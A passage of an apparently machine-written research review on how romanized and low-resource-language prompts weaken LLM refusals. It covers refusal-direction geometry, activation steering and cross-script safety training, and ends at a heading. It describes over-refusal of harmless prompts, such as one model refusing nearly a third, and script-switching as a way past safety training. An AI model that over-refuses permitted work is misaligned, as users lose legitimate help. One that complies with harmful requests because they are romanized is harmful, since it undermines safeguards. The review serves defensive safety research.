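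Even after that correction, GPT-5.5 (0.790) and Claude Opus 4.8 (0.786) had nearly the same automatic score. Native speakers preferred GPT-5.5, rating it 10.73 out of 12 and Claude 9.30. Claude scored lower mainly on how natural its text sounded and how well its tone suited the question.

Sharma and colleagues call this a 357-fold underestimate of the difference, but they compare points on a 12-point scale with points on a 1-point scale. On a common scale, the ratio is about 30. The human ratings also cover only 72 answers, chosen partly because they looked problematic, with one rater for each language. They show that the automatic score misses things readers care about, but there are too few to measure how much it misses.

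This matters for safety tests because language models usually judge the answers. When Claude Opus 4.8 scored the romanized answers, its marks differed from the native speakers' by about 4 points out of 12 on average. It gave 10.4 to one Gemini answer that the native speaker gave 3. A judge that overlooks broken romanized text might record a useless answer as harmful help, or a garbled warning as a proper refusal.

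### What better comprehension would change

More capable models will presumably read romanized text better, but whether that makes them safer depends on how many of the newly understood requests they refuse. If Command A+ and TigerLLM learned to read Latin letters as well as Bangla script and refused equally often in both, their average harmful compliance rate would rise from 19.9% to about 35.9%. If they refused less often in Latin letters, to the same degree as the other four models seem to, it might reach about 41%. In either case, they would also become much more useful to people who write in romanized Bangla.

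Refusal doesn't always lag behind understanding. Gemma 4's compliance rate rose by only 3.3 points when prompts were romanized, which could be noise given how often the judges disagreed. In the study by Aziz and colleagues, an earlier Gemma model refused 70.3% of harmful prompts in the six languages with little text online, compared with 32.5% for a Llama model and 28.8% for a Qwen model of similar size.

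A model can understand requests equally well in two languages and still give harmful answers more often in one of them. In the experiment by Nawal and colleagues, Qwen-3.5-27B and Gemma-4-31B both understood at least 98% of requests in English and in Chinese. Qwen's rate of harmful answers rose from 34.7% in English to 54.2% in Chinese. Gemma's rate barely changed, from 77.2% to 77.7%, but it was higher than Qwen's in both languages.

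## Where do scripts meet inside the model, and does the refusal signal survive?

Representations of a language's two scripts seem to converge in a model's middle layers, where a word in Latin letters has much the same effect as the same word in native script. The evidence comes mostly from single words and tidy spelling. Nobody appears to have measured whether the internal signal behind refusal is equally strong in both scripts. Comparisons between languages give reason to doubt that it is, because the signal can weaken even when the model still represents a request as harmful.

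### How two spellings can converge

A transformer, the type of network behind nearly all current language models, starts by looking up a list of several thousand numbers for each token. This list is the token's state, which researchers also call its activation. The states then pass through a stack of layers, and each layer adds a correction:

new state = old state + f(states of this token and all earlier ones)

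One part of the layer, called attention, brings in information from earlier tokens. Another part transforms each state separately.

The invented tokenizer from the first section cuts *pani* into *pan* and *i*, and cuts पानी into eight fragments, so the two sequences start with no states in common. Attention lets the last token of each sequence collect information about the pieces before it, so after a few layers its state can represent the whole word. Later layers can add the word's meaning. Training favors similar states for the two spellings, though it doesn't guarantee them. Words for drinking and thirst are likely to appear near either spelling, and a model that uses the same internal features for both has to learn those associations only once.

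The last layers have to produce a next token in a particular script, so the model's representations of two scripts should be most alike somewhere in the middle layers.

### Looking inside

Normally a model converts only its final state into a prediction:

probabilities = softmax(U × state)

Applying the matrix U to the final state gives every token in the vocabulary a score, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. States have the same length at every layer, so a researcher can also apply U to an intermediate state. This technique, called the logit lens, gives a provisional prediction of the next token. The prediction can be misleading because the model wasn't trained to have U applied to its intermediate states.

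Activation patching tests cause and effect by copying a state from the model's run on one prompt into its run on another and checking how the output changes. If the output shifts toward that of the run the state came from, the state contained the relevant information.

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a state as a combination of a few features from a very long list. Many of these features correspond to something a person can recognize, such as a topic or a grammatical form. Researchers can compare two sentences by checking which features each one activates.

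### The same concept in either script

Saji, Husain and colleagues (2025), in *RomanLens*, used patching to test whether native and romanized words lead to the same concept. In the main experiment, Gemma 2 9B had to translate a Malayalam word, such as the word for "sun", into Italian. The researchers replaced the states at the end of that word with states from a prompt for translating a different Hindi word, for example "elephant". If the copied states contain the concept, the model should answer with the Italian word for "elephant". They tested the Hindi word in both Devanagari and Latin letters.

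Across 200 samples, the script of the copied word made almost no difference to the resulting probabilities. Saji and colleagues found that the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical, stayed below 0.01. The same was true when they averaged the copied states over several Indian languages to reduce the influence of any one language or script.

This is good evidence that Gemma reaches the same concept from either script, but the test was easy. It used single words with human-checked romanizations, and each prompt included five worked examples showing the model what kind of translation to do. A message like *krna chaiye* comes with no such help. The test also measured only how the states affect one Italian word, and states can differ in many ways that don't affect that word.

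When Llama 2 7B translates the French *porte* ("door") into Hindi, the logit lens shows pieces of the romanized word *darwaza* in layers 20 to 29, before the Devanagari appears. Saji and colleagues call this latent romanization, and they found it in all seven languages they measured except Chinese. It was only occasional. In most of the languages, a romanized piece exceeded 10% probability in at most about 1% of cases for a word's first token and 20% for its last.

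When the model wrote its answer in Latin letters, the answer became visible one or two layers earlier than in native script. In Gemma 2 9B, native-script words in Malayalam and Tamil appeared only from about layer 40 of 42. This difference arises while the model is writing, so it is weak evidence of how the model reads a romanized request.

### Script stays visible

In *The Latin Substrate*, Gurgurov, Saji and colleagues (2026) studied how models choose the script they write in. They tested Llama 3.1 (8B and 70B) and Aya Expanse (8B and 32B), mainly on Hindi and Arabic. Using 900 pairs of native and romanized sentences, they trained a simple classifier to identify the script from the model's internal states. Its accuracy rose from near chance in the early layers to near perfect in the later ones, while the states of the paired sentences grew less alike. The low early accuracy is puzzling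 because the two scripts share almost no tokens and should be easy to tell apart from the start.

The researchers then calculated the average difference between the model's states for romanized and native-script text, and added this difference to its states while it answered 70 new prompts. Adding a moderate amount switched the script of most answers and largely preserved their content. The difference calculated from Hindi and Arabic also turned most answers in other non-Latin scripts, including Greek, Thai and Cyrillic, into Latin letters. The reverse was less consistent, with some Polish answers drifting toward Cyrillic, some Indonesian ones toward Thai and some French ones toward Arabic.

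A few attention heads, the separate units that make up attention, strongly influenced this choice. In Llama 3.1 8B, copying the activity of five heads from Devanagari runs into romanized runs made every answer switch to Devanagari. As controls, copying five random heads or the five lowest-ranked heads switched no answers. Switching from Devanagari to Latin letters worked for 77% of prompts, and the contributions were spread over many more heads.

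Gurgurov and colleagues infer from this asymmetry that Latin script occupies a broad region of the model's internal space, while other scripts form tighter clusters. This fits their results, but they present it as a schematic and did not measure the size of the regions. The Latin region may be broad simply because many languages use Latin letters.

### Serbian in Cyrillic and Latin

Serbian allows a cleaner comparison than Hindi. People write it in both scripts, and converting between them loses almost nothing. Karne (2026), in *One Language, Two Scripts*, took 30 Serbian sentences, each with a paraphrase and an unrelated sentence, and compared their sparse autoencoder features in five Gemma 3 models with 270 million to 27 billion parameters. The two versions of a sentence share no tokens, but Karne made sure that they had similar numbers of them. The measure is

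overlap = features active in both sentences ÷ features active in at least one

If two sentences activate 100 features each and share 73, the overlap is 73 ÷ 127, or about 0.57. The table shows averages over all models and layers.

| Comparison | Overlap |
|---|---|
| Same sentence, Cyrillic and Latin | 0.58 |
| Sentence in one script, its paraphrase in the other | 0.47 |
| Unrelated sentences, Cyrillic and Latin | 0.28 |
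| Unrelated sentences, Serbian and English | 0.19 |

The features evidently depend much more on meaning than on tokens. Overlap was about 0.54 for a sentence and its paraphrase in the same script, compared with 0.58 for the same sentence in two scripts. Karne concludes that script matters less than wording, but with 30 sentences, the difference is too small to be strong evidence for this. The trend with model size is clearer. Overlap between scripts rose from 0.50 in the smallest model to 0.65 in the largest for the same sentence, and fell from about 0.42 to 0.21 for unrelated sentences.

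Serbian is close to a best case because both its scripts have standard spelling and plenty of published text, while romanized Bangla has neither. Karne also measured only which features were active and did not test whether the shared ones affect what the model does.

Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure*, seem at first to contradict this. They looked for units (single neurons or autoencoder features) that respond mainly to one language. When they romanized text by machine, the units for a language hardly matched those for its native script, with an overlap typically below 0.3. Even removing the accents from romanized Hindi produced a mostly different set of units, whereas shuffling the words of a sentence changed the set much less. The separation between scripts persisted in Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B, which can translate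 romanized text reasonably well.

The two results are compatible because the studies counted different things. Verma and colleagues selected units that distinguish one language from another, which excludes any unit that responds to a concept in every language. Karne counted all active features. A model can represent both the meaning two sentences share and the script each is written in.

Verma and colleagues found that the units for romanized text had almost no overlap with those for English, so romanized text may not benefit from English safety training even though it looks more like English. They suggest that a change of script might alter safety behavior by sending text through different parts of the network, but they did not test refusals.

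### Measuring the refusal signal

To find the refusal direction, researchers run harmful and harmless prompts through a model and record the state at one layer, usually at the end of the prompt. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, used 128 prompts of each kind per language. The direction is the difference between the two averages:

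r = mean state of harmful prompts − mean state of harmless prompts

Dividing r by its length gives r̂, which has length 1. Any prompt's state h then gets a score, its projection onto the direction:

score = h · r̂

In a simplified model, each state has two numbers instead of thousands. In native script, harmless prompts average (1, 1) and harmful ones (4, 5). The difference is (3, 4), which has length 5, so r̂ is (0.6, 0.8). A new prompt with the state (4, 4) scores 0.6 × 4 + 0.8 × 4 = 5.6. If the model tends to refuse when the score is above 4, it will probably refuse this prompt.

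Now suppose romanizing any prompt shifts its state by (−1.5, −2). The new prompt moves to (2.5, 2) and scores only 3.1, so the model will probably answer it. The averages change as follows.

| Prompts | Mean state | Mean score |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless, native script | (1, 1) | 1.4 |
| Harmful, native script | (4, 5) | 6.4 |
| Harmless, romanized | (−0.5, −1) | −1.1 |
| Harmful, romanized | (2.5, 3) | 3.9 |

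The difference between the two romanized averages is still (3, 4), so both scripts have the same refusal direction, and harmful prompts are as far from harmless ones as before. But the average harmful prompt now falls just short of the threshold. Finding the same direction in two scripts therefore would not prove that refusal works equally well in both.

The name "refusal direction" is also slightly misleading. The calculation compares harmful prompts with harmless ones, so the score may measure whether the model recognizes harm as much as whether it is about to refuse. Aziz and colleagues call the same quantity a harmfulness direction, and Wang and colleagues cite research suggesting that models represent harmfulness and refusal separately.

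### Why shared meaning is not enough

Two states can be similar overall and still have different refusal scores. In the example, the romanized prompt moved a distance of 2.5 and was no longer refused. It could have moved twice as far in another direction, to (8, 1), and kept its score of 5.6. A real state has thousands of dimensions, so overall similarity may barely change when the state shifts in the direction that matters for refusal. Karne's average overlap of 0.58 is also low enough that many features could respond to only one script.

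Refusing a request also takes more than recognizing a word. Saji and colleagues showed that the model can get "elephant" from either spelling. To refuse, it has to infer the intention of a whole request from its words and connect that intention with declining. Pretraining can teach the model to link two spellings, but it learns to connect harmful intentions with refusal mainly from safety training, which probably contains very little informal romanization.

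The shared middle layers are still a reasonable place to look for a remedy, and Yang and colleagues' LASA targets them in safety training.

### A universal direction?

Wang and colleagues translated harmful and harmless English prompts into 13 languages, including Arabic, Thai and Yoruba. In Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B, the refusal directions of different languages were roughly parallel. Adding the direction from English, German or Thai to a model's states made it refuse more harmful requests in the other languages. They call the refusal direction universal across "safety-aligned" languages, those in which a model already refuses reliably. Yoruba was the main exception. Adding the English direction to Gemma 2 cut its compliance with harmful requests to zero in most languages, but only from 58% to 28% in Yoruba.

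Wang and colleagues suggest that models refuse less in some languages, even though the refusal direction is the same everywhere, because harmful and harmless prompts are less clearly separated outside English. They measured this with the silhouette score, which approaches 1 when two groups form tight, distant clusters and 0 when they overlap. The table shows their results for Llama 3.1 8B.

| Language | Silhouette score | Harmful compliance rate |
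|---|---|---|
| English | 0.50 | 1.9% |
| German | 0.22 | 3.5% |
| Thai | 0.24 | 10.0% |
| Chinese | 0.23 | 11.9% |
| Yoruba | 0.32 | 82.9% |

English does have the clearest separation, but among the other four languages, Yoruba has the highest silhouette score and by far the highest compliance rate, so poor separation can't be the whole explanation. A shift like the one in the invented example would produce this pattern, because it lowers the scores of harmful prompts without bringing them closer to the harmless ones.

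Aziz and colleagues found such a shift. They combined the directions of ten widely used languages and scored prompts in 23 languages. In most of them, a randomly chosen harmful prompt had a better than 85% chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. But in languages with little text online, harmful prompts scored lower, often below the range in which models refuse. When the researchers used the scores to classify prompts, one or two examples of each kind in the target language were often enough to find a better threshold. Models still answered some harmful prompts after the researchers raised their scores, so low scores don't explain every failure.

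### Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik

Yoruba was the only clearly low-resource language in Wang and colleagues' set. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (Ivanova, October 2026) tested three more, Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik, on one model, Qwen2.5 14B. The table gives the model's harmful compliance rate before and after adding the English refusal direction.

| Language | Compliance before | Compliance after | Silhouette score |
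|---|---|---|---|
| English | 4.9% | – | 0.36 |
| Belarusian | 24.7% | 1% | 0.17 |
| Tajik | 92.0% | 43% | 0.07 |
| Bashkir | 87.9% | 41% | 0.05 |

The English direction helped in all three languages, but much less completely in Tajik and Bashkir. Ivanova concludes that universality is a matter of degree. The compliance figures probably overstate the danger somewhat, because they count every response that isn't a refusal, even a confused one, as compliance. She doesn't report whether adding the direction caused over-refusal.

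Directions from the weaker languages transferred poorly. Ivanova tested whether each direction influences refusal, and the Bashkir one changed the English refusal rate by only 1 point. She says that neither the Bashkir nor the Tajik direction reliably affects any language. That seems too strong for Tajik, whose direction changed the refusal rate by 28 points in English and 47 in Belarusian. Some of these failures may also reflect poor measurement, because a model that rarely refuses in a language leaves few refusals from which to calculate a direction.

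The measured similarity also depends on the layer. At layer 30, where Ivanova calculated the refusal directions, the Bashkir direction was almost perpendicular to the English one, with a cosine similarity of about −0.01, where 1 means parallel. The Bashkir direction came closest to the English one around layers 35 to 40, and the Tajik direction around layers 20 to 25. A researcher who checks only the best layer for English could conclude that another language has no refusal signal when the signal appears at a different layer.

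Comparing Tajik with Farsi might also reveal something about script, because speakers of the two largely understand each other but Tajik uses Cyrillic instead of Arabic script. Ivanova did not test Farsi, and the comparison would have been rough because Farsi also has far more text online.

### Steering that failed in Arabic

*Latent Space Refusal Anchoring for Low-Resource African Languages* (Faruna, 2026) tried the English direction as a remedy. Faruna calculated it from 100 harmful and 50 harmless English prompts, then kept the score of every state at or above a chosen minimum while the model answered. In Llama 3.1 70B, this raised refusals of harmful prompts by 96 to 100 percentage points in Yoruba, Igbo, Igala and Hausa, but lowered them by 20 points in Arabic. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5 7B at the strongest setting.

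| Language | Harmful prompts refused, before | Harmful prompts refused, after | Harmless prompts refused, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yoruba | 1% | 36% | 24% |
| Hausa | 4% | 55% | 50% |
| Igbo | 22% | 60% | 10% |
| Igala | 2% | 51% | 6% |
| Swahili | 2% | 13% | 12% |
| Arabic | 11% | 1% | 0% |

The model became much better at refusing the right prompts in Igala and Igbo, but in Hausa it refused harmless prompts almost as often as harmful ones. Faruna manually checked 128 responses and found that most apparent refusals by the smaller models were statements that the model was unsure of the language.

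Faruna warns against using the method in Arabic and writes that it fails there on every model and at every strength, but his tables contain exceptions. Refusals in Qwen didn't change at the lowest strength, and in Llama 3 8B one version of the method reportedly raised Arabic refusals by 21 points. That model's starting rate was supposedly 90%, which would bring it to 111%, so at least one of these figures must be wrong or come from a different test.

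Qwen's starting refusal rate is also hard to reconcile with other evidence. Faruna reports that it refused 11% of harmful Arabic prompts, while Wang and colleagues found that Qwen2.5 7B complied with 16.3%. The prompts differed, but such a large gap suggests that the two studies also recognized Arabic refusals differently. Wang and colleagues report that adding refusal directions reduced compliance across the languages they tested, which include Arabic.

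Faruna attributes the failure to a geometric mismatch between Arabic and English. His evidence is the distance between the two languages' average states for harmful prompts, not between their refusal directions. By that measure, Yoruba is even further from English (0.95) than Arabic is (0.90), but steering worked in Yoruba. Script is another possible explanation, since Arabic is the only one of the six languages that doesn't use Latin letters. Repeating the test in Arabizi would show whether the language or the script causes the problem.

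### The missing comparison

No published study seems to have calculated the refusal direction for the same language in two scripts. Ifebi and colleagues come closest. They claim that romanization destroys the internal signal of harm, but they identify the measurements they show as coming from ordinary translations. Nawal and colleagues romanized Hindi and Chinese requests, but they recorded the models' behavior, not their internal states.

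Indirect evidence about what such a study would find is mixed. In Llama 3.1 8B, Aziz and colleagues found that the direction affects refusal most at layer 10 of 32, while Gurgurov and colleagues found that the scripts separate mainly in later layers, so the two scripts may still be close together when the signal forms. But GPT-4.1 mini and three other models in BanglaShield refused fewer romanized requests even though they appeared to understand them, as we would expect if romanization lowered the score.

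A direct test is possible because BanglaShield contains each prompt in both scripts and three of its six models come from families with public weights. Researchers could calculate the direction in Bangla script and score the romanized versions of the same prompts at every layer. If scores for harmful and harmless prompts fell by similar amounts, the model would still be detecting harm, and lowering the threshold might restore refusals. If the scores overlapped, no threshold could separate the two groups along that direction, and the model would probably need to learn to read romanized Bangla better. The test would need harmless prompts that are closer in topic to the harmful ones than BanglaShield's product complaints are. A third set of prompts, in people's own spelling, would show whether informal romanization weakens the signal further.

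## Does safety training carry over to scripts it did not include?

Safety training often carries over to scripts it did not include, if the model already knows the language that uses the script. In three recent studies, models trained to refuse harmful requests in some languages also helped with fewer such requests in other languages, including several whose scripts were missing from the training data. None of these studies used romanized text. A fourth study, which tested Arabizi, found that two models trained on standard Arabic refused nearly half of harmless requests.

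### The coverage gap

Pretraining data come mostly from the web, where people write however they like. Romanized Hindi gets into the data through comments and forum posts without anyone planning it. Safety training needs requests paired with suitable answers. Someone has to write, translate or generate each pair, so the safety data won't include a written form that nobody thinks of.

*How I Aligned Your Model* (Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag, 2026) describes why wider language coverage is hard to achieve, even for developers who want it. Hiring native speakers for sensitive safety work is slow and expensive, human testers rarely cover languages with little text online, machine translation misses locally specific harms, and language models often refuse to generate harmful examples. The paper's own training corpus covers 44 languages but lists no romanized form of any of them. Yang and colleagues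 trained LASA on only English, Chinese and Korean.

Neuwinger and colleagues tested how far open models' existing safety training carries over, using 200 harmful English prompts and versions of them in 59 other languages. They also wrote harmless prompts with nearly the same wording to measure over-refusal. The table shows percentages.

| Model | Harmful compliance, English | Harmful compliance, other languages | Harmless prompts refused |
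|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.5 | 0.4 | 3.5 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.0 | 0.4 | 31.8 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 6.5 | 4.2 | 3.2 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 0.0 | 13.7 | 4.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 13.0 | 5.3 | 7.7 |

Olmo helped with none of the English requests but with 13.7% of those in other languages. Llama did worse in English, so models aren't always less safe in other languages. GPT-OSS refused almost a third of the harmless prompts (last column), though it looks as safe as Qwen3.5 in the other columns. The true over-refusal rates may be somewhat lower, because human raters agreed with only 65% of the "harmless" labels. *TukaBench* also reports that models often refuse close to half of harmless prompts in African languages.

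### How training in one language affects another

A model uses many of the same parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, for all its languages. Training it to refuse in one language therefore changes how it behaves in others. Miao, Qiu and colleagues (2026) work out in *Who Bridges Safety?* when such a change helps. Their derivation concerns languages, but it applies equally to two scripts. Suppose a developer trains refusals only in native script. After one small training step,

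change in romanized loss ≈ −η × Σ (native gradient × romanized gradient)

Here the loss is low when the model gives the desired refusals, η is the step size, and a gradient is the rate at which the loss rises as a parameter increases. The sum runs over all the model's parameters, but the invented example below has only three.

| Parameter | Native gradient | Romanized gradient | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
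| Used for refusing in both scripts | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| Used only for native script | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Used only for romanized text | 0 | 1 | 0 |

With a step size of 0.01, the romanized loss falls by about 0.06, while the native loss falls by 0.01 × (9 + 4) = 0.13. The romanized form gets slightly less than half the benefit, all through the shared parameter. If the two gradients for that parameter had opposite signs, training in native script would make romanized refusals worse. Sharing parameters is therefore not enough, as Miao and colleagues point out, because the same change to those parameters must also reduce the loss on both forms.

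Over-refusal can spread in the same way. If a training step makes the model refuse anything that contains an alarming word, the model will do so in every written form that uses the affected parameters.

There is some evidence that languages with little text online benefit less from safety training. Aziz and colleagues restored refusals in such languages by adding a refusal direction taken from widely used languages, but they had to add more of it.

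### Safety data from templates

Neuwinger and colleagues produce training data for many languages by separating the frame of a request from the words that make it harmful. A language model replaces those words with labeled blanks, such as "illicit substance", and translates the template. It also writes two paraphrases of each template. It then fills the blanks in three ways: with harmful terms, with harmless ones, and with names of groups or events that matter locally. A second model checks the results at several stages. This process turned 2,500 English prompts into about 1.8 million prompts in 44 languages.

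The researchers then trained several models in two stages. The first was supervised fine-tuning on a mixture of refusals, answers to harmless prompts and general instructions, with the general instructions making up about three quarters of the training signal. The second was direct preference optimization, using pairs of answers that the model itself had written:

loss = −log σ(0.1 × (gain of better answer − gain of worse answer)) + 0.2 × supervised loss on better answer

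An answer's gain is the increase in its log-probability since the second stage began, and σ maps any number to one between 0 and 1. By then the models rarely complied with harmful requests, so few of those requests produced a usable pair, and the second stage mostly trained the models not to refuse harmless ones. For the Swiss model Apertus, 53,184 of the 58,272 pairs came from harmless prompts, where the better answer helps and the worse one refuses.

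### Armenian and Georgian

The test covers 16 languages that are missing from the new training data. Fourteen share a script with at least one training language. For example, Nepali shares Devanagari with Hindi, and Zulu uses Latin letters. The other two, Armenian and Georgian, each have their own alphabet, which no training language uses. The table gives harmful compliance rates before and after training, averaged from the rates Neuwinger and colleagues report for each language.

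| Model | 43 trained languages | 14 held-out languages, script in training | Armenian and Georgian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 8B | 10.2 → 1.1 | 10.7 → 2.4 | 13.0 → 1.2 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 24.3 → 2.8 | 16.5 → 3.4 | 5.9 → 3.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16.0 → 2.0 | 16.2 → 2.1 | 14.8 → 2.3 |

Apertus and Llama improved as much in the two unfamiliar alphabets as in the languages they had trained on. Apertus's weakest results were in Hausa (11.1% to 6.9%) and Zulu (12.4% to 9.7%), two held-out languages that use Latin letters.

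The next table shows the share of harmless prompts that each model refused before and after training. These results suggest that the models did not simply start refusing everything in an alphabet absent from safety training.

| Model | English | Average of other languages | Armenian | Georgian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 8B | 20.8 → 6.2 | 10.3 → 6.3 | 8.9 → 4.0 | 5.6 → 5.3 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 10.3 → 10.1 | 2.7 → 19.8 | 1.6 → 0.0 | 0.0 → 0.0 |
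| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.4 → 5.8 | 4.5 → 5.3 | 12.1 → 0.0 | 3.1 → 0.0 |

Apertus is the most convincing case of safety training carrying over to scripts it did not include. After the training, it helped with 1.1% of harmful requests in Armenian, down from 12.2%, and it also refused fewer harmless ones. Llama's figures look even better, but its 0% rates may come from small samples, since some of the averages include languages with fewer than 30 scored answers.

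Olmo probably understood little Armenian before the safety training. It helped with only 5.4% of harmful requests in Armenian, compared with an average of 21.5% across languages, yet it almost never refused harmless ones, so its answers were most likely confused. Something similar may explain the result for Amharic, which was in the training data and was the only language there written in its script. Olmo's harmful compliance in Amharic rose from 5.8% to 23.1%, perhaps because the training taught it to write usable Amharic before it taught it to refuse. The other two models improved in Amharic, so including a script in the training data doesn't guarantee that a given model will learn to refuse in it.

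In Olmo, over-refusal also spread to held-out languages. Its refusal rate on harmless prompts rose from 8.8% to 36.1% in Belarusian and from 0.8% to 28.7% in Icelandic. The English rate hardly changed, so a developer who checked only English would have missed the increase.

"Held out" has a limited meaning here because the models had already been through their developers' own safety training, which may have included some Armenian. The training and test prompts also came from the same template process, though from different English originals, so they may resemble each other more than real requests do. The additional training also lowered Llama's score on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, from 84.0 to 68.5.

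### Basing refusal on the middle layers

Yang and colleagues expected refusals to transfer better if the model based them on the layer where language matters least. Their method, LASA, first finds that layer. The researchers run the same requests through the model in several languages. At every layer, they calculate one silhouette score for how tightly the states group by request and another for how tightly they group by language. They choose the layer where the request score exceeds the language score by the most, which is layer 14 of 32 in Llama 3.1 8B and layer 19 of 28 in Qwen2.5 7B.

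The second step leaves the model unchanged and trains a small additional network, the interpreter, to recognize harmful requests from the state at the chosen layer. If *p* is the probability of harm that the interpreter assigns, then

loss = −log *p* for a harmful request, −log(1 − *p*) for a harmless one

In the third step, the model learns to act on the interpreter's output. When the interpreter detects harm, LASA precedes the answer with a short instruction to refuse in the user's language. This training uses KTO, a form of preference optimization that needs individual answers labeled good or bad rather than pairs of answers.

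The safety data, in English, Chinese and Korean, came from the existing PKU-SafeRLHF collection. Yang and colleagues tested the result in ten languages on two sets of harmful prompts, with GPT-4o as the judge. They also trained the same models on the same three languages by supervised fine-tuning and by KTO without the interpreter. The table shows harmful compliance rates, averaged over both prompt sets, for the seven languages not in the training data.

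| Model | Held-out languages | Original | Supervised | KTO | LASA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Thai, Arabic, Bangla (script not in training) | 30.0 | 10.0 | 5.0 | 4.2 |
| | Italian, Javanese, Vietnamese (Latin) | 12.0 | 2.3 | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| | Swahili (Latin) | 52.0 | 41.5 | 22.0 | 12.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Thai, Arabic, Bangla (script not in training) | 20.3 | 5.3 | 8.7 | 5.0 |
| | Italian, Javanese, Vietnamese (Latin) | 10.7 | 3.5 | 3.8 | 1.8 |
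| | Swahili (Latin) | 71.0 | 59.0 | 65.0 | 19.0 |

Refusals carried over to the three unfamiliar scripts even without LASA. Supervised fine-tuning alone cut harmful compliance in Thai, Arabic and Bangla by two thirds in Llama and about three quarters in Qwen. It helped much less in Swahili, even though Swahili uses the same letters as English. LASA's main advantage was in Swahili, where it did far better than either alternative. The size of that advantage is a little uncertain, because GPT-4o's judgments matched human ones on only 80% of a small sample of Swahili answers, compared with 96.5% across all ten languages.

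The interpreter can detect harm only if the model has correctly represented the meaning of the request. Within the Qwen2.5 series, models that scored higher on general knowledge questions in Swahili had interpreters that recognized harmful Swahili requests more accurately, though accuracy rose less at higher Swahili scores. Yang and colleagues fit a curve that matches these results almost perfectly, but it has three adjustable parameters and covers only one family of models, so the close fit is weaker evidence than it appears. The general relationship is plausible, and it suggests that LASA would work on romanized text only in models that process such text well.

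Yang and colleagues tested ordinary tasks in several languages, and performance stayed about the same. On MT-Bench, a set of conversation tasks, the score outside English rose from 66.3 to 67.3 for Llama and fell from 61.1 to 59.4 for Qwen. A model that refused most requests in other languages would have scored much lower. However, the researchers did not test harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, so over-refusal on sensitive topics could have gone undetected.

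### Training only the shared pathways

Miao and colleagues try to find the parts of a model that produce refusals and train only those. For each language, they take 802 harmful requests with refusals and 1,000 ordinary requests with helpful answers. They estimate how much each neuron contributes to the answer, and in each layer they keep the top 3% for refusals, excluding those that also rank high for ordinary answers. They then link neurons in neighboring layers if the two tend to be active together on harmful requests or if changing one changes the other. They call the linked neurons safety pathways, some of which appear both in English and in another language.

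The shared pathways matter for refusal. Replacing the activity of their neurons with its average on ordinary requests raised Qwen3 8B's harmful compliance rate on one benchmark from 32.5% to 91.7%. When the same was done to a random set of neurons of equal size, the rate was 32.3%. In Llama 3.1 8B, replacing the activity of the shared neurons raised the rate from 31.4% to 52.7%.

For training, the researchers translated harmful English requests and their refusals into nine languages. They used ordinary supervised fine-tuning but updated only the parameters in the English safety pathways:

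new parameters = old parameters − η × mask × gradient

The mask is 1 for those parameters, less than 1% of the total, and 0 for all others.

To test transfer, Miao and colleagues left one language at a time out of the training data for Gemma 2 9B. When they left out Bangla, Korean or Nepali, none of the remaining training languages used the same script as the omitted one. The table gives harmful compliance rates on two benchmarks before and after training.

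| Language left out | Script in training | MultiJail | AdvBench-x |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bangla | No | 13.0 → 7.3 | 4.8 → 1.4 |
| Korean | No | 10.2 → 1.9 | 4.8 → 0.6 |
| Nepali | No | 13.7 → 2.9 | 3.9 → 0.6 |
| Afrikaans | Yes | 4.4 → 2.9 | 2.7 → 0.2 |
| Hungarian | Yes | 9.2 → 4.4 | 2.1 → 0.6 |

The rates fell in every language, and the largest drops on MultiJail were in Korean and Nepali, whose scripts were not in the training data. However, the figures for individual languages are uncertain, because the paper gives the untrained Gemma a MultiJail rate in Bangla of 13.0% in this comparison and 20.3% in another.

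Training on English alone worked well for Gemma but not for Qwen3 8B. Gemma's average rate on MultiJail fell from 12.3% to 3.9% with English data and to 2.3% with data in all languages. Qwen's rate was 15.2% before training, 23.4% after English-only training and 8.3% after training in all languages. The English data may not have made Qwen worse, because the untrained model's rate is 28.1% in another comparison in the paper. Either way, training in all languages helped Qwen far more than training in English alone.

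It is also unclear how much the choice of pathways contributes. Miao and colleagues compared their method with LoRA, a common fine-tuning method that adds a small number of new parameters to a model. On MultiJail, both methods brought Gemma to 2.5% and Llama to 5.0% and 5.9%. Only Qwen showed a large difference, with 8.3% for the pathways and 24.9% for LoRA. In Gemma and Llama, most of the transfer seems to come from the multilingual data.

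Over-refusal stayed low. On XSTest, which contains harmless English prompts that sound dangerous, the refusal rate fell from 0.8% to 0.4% for Gemma and from 6.4% to 4.0% for Llama, but rose from 1.6% to 5.6% for Qwen. On exam questions in several languages, all three models refused less than 1% of the questions. Exam questions rarely sound dangerous, though, so over-refusal in the left-out languages is largely unmeasured.

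### Familiar letters are not enough

In all three studies, refusals carried over to unfamiliar scripts about as well as to familiar ones. The languages that benefited least, such as Swahili, Hausa and Zulu, are mostly written in Latin letters, but they all appear relatively rarely in models' training data.

Faruna (2026) reports a similar pattern in *LSR*, a test of Gemini 2.5 Flash. The model refused about 90% of harmful prompts in English but only 35% to 55% in Yoruba, Igbo, Hausa and Igala, all of which use Latin letters. This is weak evidence because the test used only 14 prompts per language and scored responses by searching for English refusal phrases. The English prompts were also blunt, while the others placed the request in a cultural or historical setting.

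Latin letters are therefore little reason to expect English refusals to carry over to romanized Hindi. The success with Armenian and Thai doesn't settle the question either, since both have standard spelling and plenty of published text in their own scripts, which romanized Hindi lacks. If transfer depends on the amount of pretraining text, transfer to romanized Hindi should be between transfer to Thai and transfer to Swahili. Even that may be optimistic, because GPT-4.1 mini complied with more harmful requests in romanized Bangla despite apparently understanding them.

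### What happens in Arabizi

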